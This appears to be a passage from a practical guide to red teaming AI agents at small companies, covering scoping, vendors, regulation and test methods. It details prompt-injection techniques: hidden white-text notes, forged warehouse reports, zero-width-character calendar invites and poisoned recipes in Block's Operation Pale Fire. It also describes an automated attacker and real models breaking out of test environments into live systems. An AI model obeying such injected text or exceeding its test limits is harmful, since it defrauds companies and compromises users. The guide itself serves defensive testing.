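Employees can read the code, see the logs and ask the developer why a check is missing. In SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI*, Matt Honea, security chief at a health AI company, argues that red teaming a model requires a deep understanding of the system. A company can give a contractor the same access, but the contractor may spend several paid days learning what an employee already knows.

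Insiders also know the business, though an outsider can learn some of it by talking to the head of support for an hour. The outsider may even ask better questions, because employees stop noticing the assumptions they share.

The strongest argument for insiders is that they are still there to test the system after a fix and whenever it changes. A contract with outside testers should include a retest, but it won't cover changes nobody has planned yet.

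Outsiders bring fresh assumptions, which Ren, Cheon and Li recommend as a remedy for inertia. But outside testers have habits of their own, and one who runs the same prompts against every client will miss whatever is unusual about a particular agent. A company's own support and warehouse staff can also bring some fresh assumptions.

Some outsiders have skills that a small company could never use full-time, for example from attacking dozens of agents. But an AI specialist may know little about ordinary software, or the reverse, a gap that Sinha and colleagues also describe. The company should ask for evidence that an outsider knows both, such as an earlier finding in which a misled model exploited a weak permission check.

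Finally, customers are more likely to believe an outsider. CSET thinks that external partners can provide "some measure" of independent review to firms that cannot have a board of their own. The review is only partly independent because the company pays the tester and usually sets the limits of the test. Both outsourced testers in the Chinese interviews described pressure to go easy, and Ren, Cheon and Li report that third-party testers often negotiate their plans with clients. A useful report states who chose the scope, what access the testers had and what they left out. A three-day test with a customer account may miss risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

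For most small companies, it makes sense to do routine testing internally and bring in outsiders on particular occasions. The clearest is when the agent is about to get a capability that could cause expensive or irreversible damage. Others are when the only capable tester built the feature, when an important customer asks for outside testing, or when the internal team has found nothing for several exercises. Even a company with an established red team can miss things. Outsiders have reported flaws in GitLab's AI assistant, for example.

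### Contractors, bug bounties and exchanges

A small company can get outside testing by hiring a contractor, offering a bug bounty or trading testers with another company.

| | Contractor | Bug bounty | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fee | Rewards, plus staff time to check every report | An engineer's time in return |
| Who picks the target | The company, with the contractor's advice | The testers, within published rules | The two companies together |
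| What testers see | Code and a test copy, if the contract allows | Usually what any customer sees | Whatever the companies trust each other with |
| Weight with customers | Highest | Some, if the programme is active | Little |

Forrester's 2025 blog post *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full-stack assessment, which also covers the software and infrastructure around the model. Forrester sells research and advice, and the post promotes one of its reports and a conference. The post doesn't break down the contracts behind the figures, and prices may have changed since.

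Assuming an engineer costs the kitchenware company $600 a day, $25,000 pays for about 42 person-days, or three and a half internal exercises. The upper price would pay for 333 person-days, more than two years of the red team's time. It would take 250 false refunds at the $100 limit to lose $25,000, so a basic test is hard to justify by refunds alone, though a leak of customers' addresses could cost far more.

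Testing at the cheap end of the range may also leave out infrastructure and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), which matter most for an agent. Forrester notes that these often go untested because of the cost. The refund service that checks the $100 limit is one such component. A small company may do better to hire one skilled person for a few days to answer a single question about the agent's tools.

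In a bug bounty the company sets the rewards, so staff time may be the larger expense. If 40 reports arrive in the first month and each takes an hour to check, checking them all takes five person-days, even if only two are valid. The testers may also attack the live agent and reach real customers' orders unless the company gives them a test copy. A bounty makes more sense once the internal team has stopped finding easy flaws, since until then the company would be paying outsiders for flaws it could have found itself.

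An exchange could be as simple as two companies lending each other an engineer for four days a year. The companies should not be competitors, and they need written permission for the attacks, a confidentiality agreement and made-up data. The obvious weakness is that testers may be too polite, because each knows the other company will attack her own product next. Published accounts of such exchanges seem to be rare, so the argument for them is based on their low cost and what the engineers would learn.

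### How to choose a vendor

In February 2026, OWASP published a guide for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. It covers both testing services and automated tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises its criteria, several of which a small company can check in one call:

- Good vendors hold conversations of many turns with the system and can reproduce their results. Weak ones present a stock library of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety rules, as original work.
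- Good vendors design tests for the customer's system, have a person verify severe findings and explain what each failure would do to the business. Promises of one-click testing or complete coverage are a warning sign.
- For an agent, the vendor must test tool calls and the actions that follow, including whether an ordinary user can get the agent to use an administrator's tool. A vendor that examines only the model's text will miss those risks.
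- The vendor should explain how it calculates its scores, and report measurable quantities such as how often the agent makes an unsafe tool call.
- The vendor should say how long it keeps the customer's data, who can see it and whether it passes any of it to another company's model.

The criteria also include an isolated environment for destructive tool calls and logs detailed enough to replay an attack. A good first question for the kitchenware company to ask the vendor is how it would try to get an undeserved refund out of the agent. A competent tester will soon ask what the refund service checks independently of the agent.

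usd (2026), a German firm that sells such tests, reviewed the guide in an article named after it and found it solid but limited. OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones that call tools, and usd objects that a supposedly simple chatbot may also process sensitive data or trigger actions. The firm also thinks OWASP gives too much prominence to automated tools and too little attention to the websites and services around the model. Since usd sells the work of human experts, it has an interest in the complaint about tools. Its point about the surrounding software agrees with Sinha and colleagues, who were not selling tests in that paper.

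### What laws and customers require

The European Union's AI Act probably does not explicitly require adversarial testing from a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model. The clearest requirement is in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities and reach could affect the whole EU market, to conduct and document adversarial testing. The kitchenware company is not such a provider, because it only uses a model.

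In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

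An agent that handles teapot refunds is unlike any of those examples, but a 60-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants should start preparing. Records of its red-team exercises would probably help it show that it had looked for weaknesses.

Small developers of image generators face an earlier deadline. From 2 December 2026, the Act will prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can apply even to unintended output if it is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they follow the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. That is hard to demonstrate without attacking the system. For child sexual abuse material, the same text leaves room for red teaming where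 national law provides a defence, so a team needs legal advice before it tries any such prompt.

The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. They concern disclosure, such as marking AI-generated content, so a red-team report would not satisfy them.

Business customers may ask for more than the law requires. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) accompanies a workbook that financial firms can use to assess their suppliers. A supplier questionnaire from GLACIS, updated in April 2026, lists red teaming as the AI counterpart of penetration testing. GLACIS is a vendor in this market and gains if such demands become normal. Neither document shows how many customers make them.

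The kitchenware company sells to households, which don't send questionnaires. A software firm of the same size that sells to banks should read each contract closely. If a contract requires independent testing, the firm will have to pay an outsider, but the internal team's records may be enough if it requires only evidence of adversarial testing. If the wording is unclear, the firm should ask the customer before spending $25,000.

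## How the scope is set

The tester needs a scope that specifies four things before testing starts: which system to attack, which attacker to imitate, which harms to look for and which actions are allowed. "Test the support agent" specifies only the system. The question suggested for a 12-day exercise, "Can a customer's email trigger a refund the customer isn't owed?", also specifies the attacker and the harm. It doesn't specify whether the tester may try this on the live agent or who keeps any money refunded.

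A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage. Its core is the attacker and the harm, and changing either one changes what the tester does. For example, a tester acting as a customer writes emails, while one acting as a warehouse worker might edit the notes on an order record, because the agent reads those too. The rules of engagement list the actions the tester is permitted to take.

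### Ranking the targets

A team that runs eight exercises a year will leave some systems untested, so it has to rank the systems. It can ask how much damage an attacker could do through each one, how much text from outsiders reaches it, and what has changed since its last test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise choosing a harmful outcome first and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attack techniques. They identify outcomes by considering what the system can do and where people use it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. At the kitchenware company, the $100 ceiling applies to each refund separately, so 50 emails in one night could cost $5,000 unless the refund service also limits the daily total.

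The model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often read base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, so an attacker can hide an instruction in it. Smaller models may not be able to read it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider testing them this way a waste of resources. A company that switches to a more capable model may therefore need to add attacks that were not worth trying before.

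A team can easily underestimate exposure, because outsiders' text can arrive indirectly. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes the consulting firm's test of a fictional travel assistant it had built. In the test, a hotel owner added a fake official notice to his own database entry, claiming that his rivals had lost their licences. When a user later asked which hotels in the town were available, the assistant named only his. The kitchenware company's order records might have a similar weakness, such as a gift message that the buyer types. When the team rates exposure, it should list every field that an outsider can fill in, as well as the email itself.

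Recent changes matter because earlier test results may no longer apply. In the table below, the company has just raised the refund limit from $50 to $100. The team scores each question from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores, so that a system that outsiders can barely reach stays low on the list.

| Target | Damage | Exposure | Recent change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds by the support agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
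| Order lookup by the support agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Tool that drafts product descriptions from suppliers' web pages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Help articles, which only staff can edit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are judgements, and so are the totals produced by multiplying them. Refunds rank first only because the refund limit has just gone up. Without that change they would score 6, and order lookup, which could leak customers' addresses, would rank first. The team should check whether changing a score by one point would change the ranking, and use the table mainly to get the head of support and the engineers debating the same risks.

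### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Once the team has chosen a target, it needs a consistent way to write down what it plans to do. Microsoft's red team describes every attack in five parts. The first is the system, which is the whole application under test. The second is the actor, the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. The other three are the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness that makes the attack possible; and the impact.

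A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as gaining access. A technique is the method used at that stage, and a procedure is the exact sequence of steps needed to reproduce it. Where possible, Microsoft links tactics and techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods, of which ATLAS covers AI. Their codes probably help a department that compares dozens of operations, but a team of two can describe its tactics and techniques in plain words.

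Applied to the support agent, the scheme can describe an attack through the model and another that avoids the model entirely:

| Part | Hidden note in an email | Direct request to the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| System | The support agent and its refund service | The refund service alone |
| Actor | A customer with an email address and one real order | An outsider who has found a leaked copy of the agent's credential |
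| Tactic and technique | Get instructions into the prompt, by indirect prompt injection | Gain access, by using a valid credential |
| Procedure | Complain about a late parcel and add a note in white text that imitates the billing department | Send the service a $100 refund request for an order that arrived undamaged |
| Weakness | The model may treat the note as genuine, and the service checks only the amount | The service accepts any request with the right credential, and checks only the amount |
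| Impact | Up to $100 lost per email | Up to $100 lost per request, with no customer email to explain it |

Both attacks succeed partly because the refund service checks only the amount. Someone who tested only the model might conclude that the company needs a better filter for hidden text, but that filter would not stop the direct request.

The scheme covers the system, the attacker and the harm. It doesn't cover what testers are permitted to do, so the team still has to write its rules of engagement separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such frameworks are often too restrictive, and encourage other teams to take whichever parts they find useful.

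Microsoft's team based the scheme on more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, that it carried out between 2021 and October 2024. Some products were models that customers reach through a cloud service, and others were systems, such as assistants and plug-ins, that connect a model to other software. The work focused mainly on application security at first, then turned increasingly to harmful content. More of the products also came to connect models to tools and databases, a shift the paper links to Microsoft's release of the AI version of its Bing search engine in February 2023. The experience is broad, but the paper illustrates its lessons with five case studies and doesn't compare how many findings each approach produced.

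Bullwinkel and colleagues' lesson about simple attacks helps the kitchenware company choose an actor. In one operation, testers tried to get an image-reading model to give instructions for illegal activities. It usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they laid the same words over a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. The people who made the pages had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. The company can reasonably start with a patient customer who has an email account and a free afternoon, and leave attackers with a research laboratory until the simple attacks stop working.

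### The software around the model

In February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall aimed an automated attacker at Lilli, the platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the attacker started with a domain name and no password. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests, and 22 of them didn't require a login.

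One of those endpoints saved users' searches in a database. The code passed the search text safely, as a parameter, but pasted the names of the data fields straight into the SQL command. Programmers rarely think of field names as something a visitor can write. The attacker noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent, so it put SQL into them. Each error message revealed a little more about the command, and after 15 attempts the database returned live data.

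CodeWall claims that within two hours its attacker had read and write access to the entire production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model usage had cost $20. The attack didn't require manipulating Lilli's language model. But Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the platform's instructions for every consultant with one command. It doesn't claim to have changed a prompt.

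McKinsey confirmed part of this account in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which acknowledges a vulnerability that the firm fixed within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. CodeWall had also reported finding 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). Price was CodeWall's only employee and was looking for customers, so he had a reason to emphasise the scale.

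The flaw therefore seems well established, but the amount of data exposed is still disputed. Some retellings claim more than CodeWall did. For example, Milliman's paper states that the attacker took the credentials of 57,000 users, while CodeWall mentioned only accounts.

DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) cites an independent analysis that called the incident a conventional security failure. The failure reached further than usual because the prompts, reference documents and users' histories shared one storage system. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. If so, earlier testing is a poor reason to leave ordinary software out of scope.

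The kitchenware company should find out where it stores the agent's system prompt. If the prompt is in the same database as the orders, and the website's order search has a flaw like Lilli's, an attacker could delete the refund policy without emailing the agent. The scope should include the refund and order services, that database and the page where staff edit help articles. A sensible first task is to list every endpoint the agent's software exposes and check which ones work without a login. This might take half a day.

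The case also shows why permission needs precise limits. Price said he considered McKinsey's published vulnerability-reporting policy explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. DHInsights reports that the test came under McKinsey's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to probe designated systems. A company that publishes such an invitation should name the systems it covers and expect automated attacks on them.

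### GitLab's rules of engagement

GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* is a detailed public example of such limits. GitLab sometimes revises the rules, as Moberly did in *Refresh Red Team rules of engagement* (2025), so a company that copies a rule should check the current wording.

Before a covert operation, GitLab's red team needs approval from at least one level of incident response leadership, from its own senior manager and from everyone who will know about the operation. The approval goes into the same record as the plan, so nobody can later claim it covers anything else. Testing some systems also requires approval from GitLab's lawyers. All other systems GitLab manages are in scope, though any employee can ask for an exclusion.

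GitLab's red team treats other companies' systems as in scope if GitLab uses them for its business, but it often needs the owner's permission first. The need for permission affects nearly every small company with an AI agent, because the model, the email service and the payment service usually belong to someone else. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply, and left those models alone. The kitchenware company should read its model provider's terms before it sends hostile prompts, and write to the provider if the terms are unclear.

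GitLab leaves employees' laptops out of scope unless the employees volunteer. If the red team breaks into a volunteer's laptop, it may look for work passwords and use them to go further into the company's systems. It won't discipline volunteers or name them in the final report. If volunteers change their minds, it will delete the data it took. For everyone, the team rules out browsing histories, home networks and attempts to trick people through personal email or social media. It uses cameras and microphones only with the owner's explicit permission.

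The team pauses work in two situations. If it suspects that it has affected a production system, it suspends the activity responsible and tells everyone who knows about the operation. It then calls in the incident responders or the engineer on duty if necessary, and looks for the cause once the problem is over. The team also pauses covert work when someone asks, through a designated channel, whether suspicious activity is theirs. If the answer is no, the person can ask the team to stay paused while the company deals with what may be a real intruder.

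GitLab's team sometimes delays reporting a vulnerability to see whether the defenders notice. It reports immediately when all three of these conditions apply: the flaw is publicly exposed, an attacker could realistically exploit it, and exploiting it would disrupt the business or expose sensitive data.

A small company should adopt the requirements for written approval and permission from outside owners, the privacy limits and both reasons for stopping. It should also keep operator logs like GitLab's, which record each technique with its time and source address. If a customer complains about a strange email during the test, the company can then check within minutes whether the red team sent it.

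The company has no full-time defenders to surprise, so it gains nothing by delaying a report. When its red teamer finds a serious flaw, she should tell the owner that day, even if only a logged-in customer could exploit it. Excluding laptops from the scope is simpler than running a volunteer scheme, and it leaves out little that matters to a question about refunds.

### Keeping an automated attacker inside the limits

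A human tester can ask whether an unfamiliar server belongs to the company, but an automated attacker, which uses a language model to choose its next step, may simply try the server. Suppose the red teamer tells an automated attacker to obtain a refund from the test copy of the support agent. The test copy refuses, so the attacker searches the files it can read and finds the address of the live refund service in an old settings file. It then sends a request to that address to get the refund. If the network lets the request through and the credential works, the attacker takes real money.

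Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during misconfigured tests. A written boundary helps, but the team shouldn't depend on a language model to respect it. The network should block every address except those of the test systems and the model provider. The test copy should have its own credentials that don't work on the live services.

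The company also has to contain the agent under attack, because a successful injection can make it issue refunds or send emails. The test copy should use a substitute refund service that records requests without paying them, and a mail server that stores every message instead of sending it. GitLab (2026) likewise puts more emphasis on local test environments in its advice to outside researchers, to protect both the researchers and its production systems.

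A spending cap matters even when the test issues no real refunds. In Milliman's exercise, a request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall made the assistant call an outside service repeatedly until it reached the service's usage limit. If the service had charged for each call, that one request could have run up a bill. An automated attacker that retries all night could do the same to the kitchenware company's account with its model provider. If the provider offers a hard spending limit, that is a better safeguard than an instruction in the scope for testers to be careful.

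These containment measures make the test somewhat less realistic. For example, the test copy might have stricter permissions than the live agent, so an attack that fails in the test would still work on customers' orders. Before the exercise, a developer should compare the two systems' prompts, permissions and software versions. The team should report any differences between the systems alongside its results.

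### How instructions steer the testers

The instructions that set limits for testers also influence what they find. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 accounts of AI red teaming, 38 of manual exercises and 190 of automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some were only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one kind of harm and defined it in detail.

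To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three areas at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The areas were physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy. For physical harm, the levels went from the general category to loss of life to instructions for making a particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and revised them according to the answers it got, and the researchers tried the prompts on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model judged.

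Attacks worked 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only the general area, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The rise from the middle level to the most specific came entirely from the psychological harm area. In the other two areas, the success rate fell as the instructions became narrower. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific target can focus the search, but can also make it too narrow or trigger a model's strongest refusals.

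Other features of the instructions were associated with larger differences. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm, and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones.

The results on examples and definitions are less certain than those on detail. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so something else about those originals could explain the difference. The four features together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the study's statistical model. A second set of attacks, by a more capable model, showed the same patterns, but people trying to steal refunds may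 respond differently from models trying to elicit harmful text.

The study supports a modest change in how a small team writes its instructions. The red teamer can give a helper the goal in one sentence and show one attack that worked elsewhere, then leave the precise definition of a false refund for the people who rate the findings. In an exercise with six days of testing, the tester could spend one day without a set question, as long as they stay within the permitted systems and actions. The team should also keep the instructions with the results so that later readers know what the testers were looking for. Feffer and colleagues point out that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

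### A one-page scope for the support agent

The kitchenware company could write its scope as follows. Ruth Hallam is its head of engineering, and Colin Pike is its founder.

| Item | What the company agrees |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer's email trigger a refund the customer isn't owed? |
| Dates | Six working days, 9 to 16 November 2026, from 9:00 to 17:00. The last day has no set question. |
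| Systems | The test copies of the support agent, refund service, order service, prompt database and help-article editor |
| Attacker | A customer with an email address and one order. Testers may read the code to save time, but must show that a customer could carry out the attack. |
| Harms | False refunds. Testers record any access to another customer's order, but leave further work on it for a later exercise. |
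| Test accounts | Five invented customers with 20 invented orders, and one staff account for the help-article editor |
| Permitted tools | Handwritten emails, a script that sends up to 500 emails a day, direct requests to the test services, and a scanner restricted to their addresses |
| Spending cap | $200 in model fees, enforced by a hard limit on a separate account. The test refund service pays no money. |
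| Exclusions | All live systems, real customers' data, outside providers' own systems, laptops, personal accounts, and any attempt to trick colleagues |
| Urgent findings | Testers phone Ruth the same day about any flaw that could affect the live agent. |
| Stopping the test | Ruth can stop it at any time by disabling the test credentials. Colin can do so if she is away. Anyone in the company can ask for a pause, which lasts until one of them replies. |
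| Records | Testers log the time, account, input and result of every attempt. They delete any real personal data they come across, after telling Ruth. |
| Approval | Ruth and Colin sign before the first test. Any change to the scope needs a new signature. |

Suppose that on the third day the red teamer finds a key in the test copy's settings that looks like the one for the live payment service. Trying it would show whether it works, but the scope excludes live systems, so she leaves it alone and phones Ruth. Ruth checks the payment service's account settings, finds that the key is live and replaces it. That fixes a serious weakness, and the red teamer can go back to the refund question that afternoon.

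## How testers find weaknesses, by hand and with tools

The kitchenware company's red teamer begins the exercise with a signed page, a test copy of the support agent and a question about undeserved refunds. She could start by writing hostile emails, and one might work. But if they all failed, she wouldn't know whether the agent had resisted the hostile text or never received it.

A tester can search more reliably by starting with the system. She maps the untrusted text that reaches the model and lists what the model can do. She uses these to form a hypothesis about an attack path, tries it with as little effort as she can, and changes it based on where it failed. She may repeat this dozens of times in a week. Once an attempt succeeds, she demonstrates what damage a real attacker could do with it.

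OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page presents version 1.0 of a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which sets out a longer form of this procedure in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, explains the phases in an announcement. Planning and scoping produces a document like the company's signed page. In reconnaissance and fingerprinting, testers work out how the target behaves and what it is built from. In surface mapping, they chart every point where someone can reach or influence it. Exploitation is the attack itself. In persistence and escalation, they check whether the attack outlasts one conversation and whether it can reach actions that should be restricted. They measure the damage in post-exploitation and impact, and the last two phases cover reporting and repair.

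OWASP was still inviting public comments on the manual in July 2026. The manual covers every kind of generative AI, so a small team can skip parts of it. The kitchenware company, for example, doesn't train its own model, so it doesn't need to test whether someone could poison the training data.

### Tracing one false refund

To find out which fields let a stranger write to the model, the red teamer sends the test agent an ordinary complaint with a different nonsense word in every field a customer can fill in. These include the subject line, the sender's name, the body, a quoted earlier reply and the gift message on the order. She then searches the logged prompt for those words. Any field whose word appears there reaches the model, and she needn't waste time hiding instructions in the others.

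An outsider would have to guess much of this. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring which family of models a system uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. An employee can look that up in the settings.

Next she lists the agent's tools, what the model supplies to each tool, and what the software behind each tool checks. The refund service checks only the $100 limit, so she expects it to refund $100 for a $38 teapot, and to do so again for the same teapot an hour later. She can confirm both in ten minutes by sending requests directly to the test service.

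ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) points out that an agent can help plan attacks on its own environment. The red teamer can email the test copy to ask which tools it has and when it may pay a refund. The answers could be wrong, so she compares them with the code. They also show her how much a curious customer could learn.

Her hypothesis should be specific enough to fail. Suppose a support employee has told her about the fixed format of the warehouse's damage reports. The red teamer writes down that a customer whose $38 teapot arrived intact can get $100 by pasting a forged warehouse report into an email. Four things have to happen for this to work:

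1. The software pastes the forged report into the prompt unchanged.
2. The model treats it as a genuine report from the warehouse.
3. The model requests $100 instead of the $38 the customer paid.
4. The refund service pays.

She already knows from the mapping and the direct requests that the first and last will probably happen. Only the two in the middle are in doubt, so she can concentrate on them.

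The amount is an important part of the hypothesis. A customer who lies about a cracked lid could probably get her $38 back from either the agent or a person, which is ordinary fraud. But no honest reading of the refund policy allows $100 for a $38 teapot, so a refund of that size would show that the agent had broken a rule. The red teamer should also send a control email with the same complaint and the same demand for $100, but without the forged report. If the agent pays that too, the forgery made no difference, and the company has the simpler problem of an agent that overpays on request.

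AISI Japan's order of work puts tests of individual prompts before attacks on the whole system, and the same order saves time here. The red teamer can paste the forged report into a test prompt to see how the model responds, and send a real email only if the result is promising. Attacks from a public list take even less effort to try, but they need to fit the application. A prompt that asks for bomb-making instructions, for example, reveals little about how the application handles refunds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking.

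Most first attempts fail, and the log usually shows how far they got. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* page treats prompt injection as a matter of degree, and asks how far the injected text got and what it made possible. For the forged report, the next attempt depends on where the last one stopped:

| What the log shows | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The report is missing from the prompt | The mail software removed it | Plain text, or another field from the map |
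| The report is in the prompt, but the model writes an ordinary reply | The model gave it little weight | A version closer to the real warehouse format |
| The model looks up the order, then declines | The report contradicts the order record | A report that agrees with the record |
| The model requests $38 | It accepted the report but took the amount from the order | A plausible reason for a larger amount |
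| The model requests $100, but the service doesn't pay | The service has a check that nobody mentioned | Nothing on this path. Record the check as a working defence. |

She should change one thing at a time, because otherwise she won't know which change helped. According to the same OWASP page, an AI red teamer does not run a port scan (a search for the network services a computer exposes). That seems like bad advice for this team, since CodeWall got into McKinsey's platform through exposed endpoints.

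Public contests give some idea of how many attempts an attack may need. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker would then need 8 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro to have at least an even chance of success, and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5.

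Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. The contestants also had an easier task than most criminals, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Still, an earlier contest points to a similar range. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that most agents broke their policies in nearly all tested situations after about 10 to 100 queries per situation. Newer models may withstand more queries. A dozen failed emails are therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, and an approach that has nearly worked is worth trying in a hundred variations.

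When an attempt succeeds, the agent's reply is poor evidence of what happened. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an assistant for any urgent emails. An injected instruction in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The answer still looks normal and helpful to the user. Dziemian and colleagues therefore had a program check the tool calls in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In most of those, a language model also judged the reply.

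The red teamer can do the same with the test refund service's records. She starts a new conversation from an ordinary test customer's account, without any of the access she used while preparing, and sends the email as a customer would. If the service records a $100 refund for an intact $38 teapot, she has shown that the attack works. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies of AI agents, points out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. How often an attack works still affects how much it matters.

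She then checks how far the damage could spread. She sends a second email about the same teapot to see whether the customer can collect twice. She also considers the gift message, which stays in the order record. An instruction hidden there would reach the model again every time the agent looked up that order, even if the next email came from an honest customer.

### Operation Pale Fire

*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, by the payments company Block, describes a search of this kind that failed for days before it succeeded. In Operation Pale Fire, Block's offensive security team attacked goose, an open-source AI agent that the company built and its staff use for programming and other work. Goose can run commands on an employee's computer, and the team wanted to know how an attacker could use it to compromise Block's employees.

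Block doesn't say when the operation took place. Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026) linked to a report in The Register on 14 January, so the operation must have happened before then. Block's staff also presented it at the BSidesSF security conference in 2026, and Conference Intel's summary of the talk, *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, implies that the operation came before Block made goose open source. However, the team's last attack went through the developers' public channels, which suggests that outsiders already knew about the project.

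The team first surveyed the extensions employees commonly used with goose, looking for any that brought in text from outside. One connected goose to Google Calendar so employees could ask what was on their calendar that day. The team found that an outsider could easily add an event to an employee's main calendar, and could do so without triggering the usual invitation email.

The team therefore planned to write instructions into a calendar event's description, which goose would read when an employee asked about the day's events. The instructions were to check for an update to the calendar extension, but following them would make goose contact the team's server and run a program from there. The program imitated an infostealer, malicious software that collects passwords and files. The team modelled the program on an infostealer that real attackers were using, so that the exercise would also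 test Block's defenders.

Newer models were better at sticking to the user's task, so the instructions had to be long, and anyone who opened the event would notice them. The team hid them by writing them in zero-width characters, which people can't see but the model could read. At the time, goose did not remove such characters.

The team sent the invitations at 8 a.m. for a 9 a.m. meeting, with a suggestion to ask goose about the day's calendar. Google's limit on invitations stopped the team after about 50. The team had not hit this limit in rehearsal because it had sent the test invitations inside the company, where the limit doesn't apply. A rehearsal therefore has to start from the attacker's position. At the kitchenware company, a test email should come from an outside address, since the mail system may treat a colleague's message differently.

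The team sent 50 invitations a day and watched for requests to its server, but none had arrived after about five days. Block lists several possible reasons. Employees could choose among many models, and instructions tuned for one might fail on another. The same model could respond differently each time, and each employee's calendar and extensions put different text around the hidden instructions. The calendar extension was also updated during the campaign, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and missed the event.

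The team's attack had many steps, but from the outside the team could observe only the last one. If nothing happened, it could be because nobody had asked about their calendar, goose had not read the event, or the model had ignored it. A team that can read its test agent's logs can tell which of these happened, so it has good reason to check them before spending five days on one approach. As the extension's update shows, a change made for other reasons can also stop an attack without removing the weakness.

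While it kept sending calendar invitations, the team looked for a more reliable route and found one in goose's recipes, workflows that employees can share as a link with instructions and settings included. When someone opened a link, goose loaded the instructions without showing them clearly. More importantly, it added them to the system prompt, where they influenced the model much more than text in a calendar event did. The failed invitations had taught the team to look for a better place in the prompt as well as better wording.

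For its second campaign, the team put links to a poisoned recipe and a video meeting in the invitations. Employees could not easily tell that the meeting's host was outside the company. The team joined the meeting, showed slides as if it were an internal training session, and walked the attendees through running the recipe. Several requests reached the server, but the infostealer never ran because a typo in the hidden instructions stopped goose from downloading and starting it.

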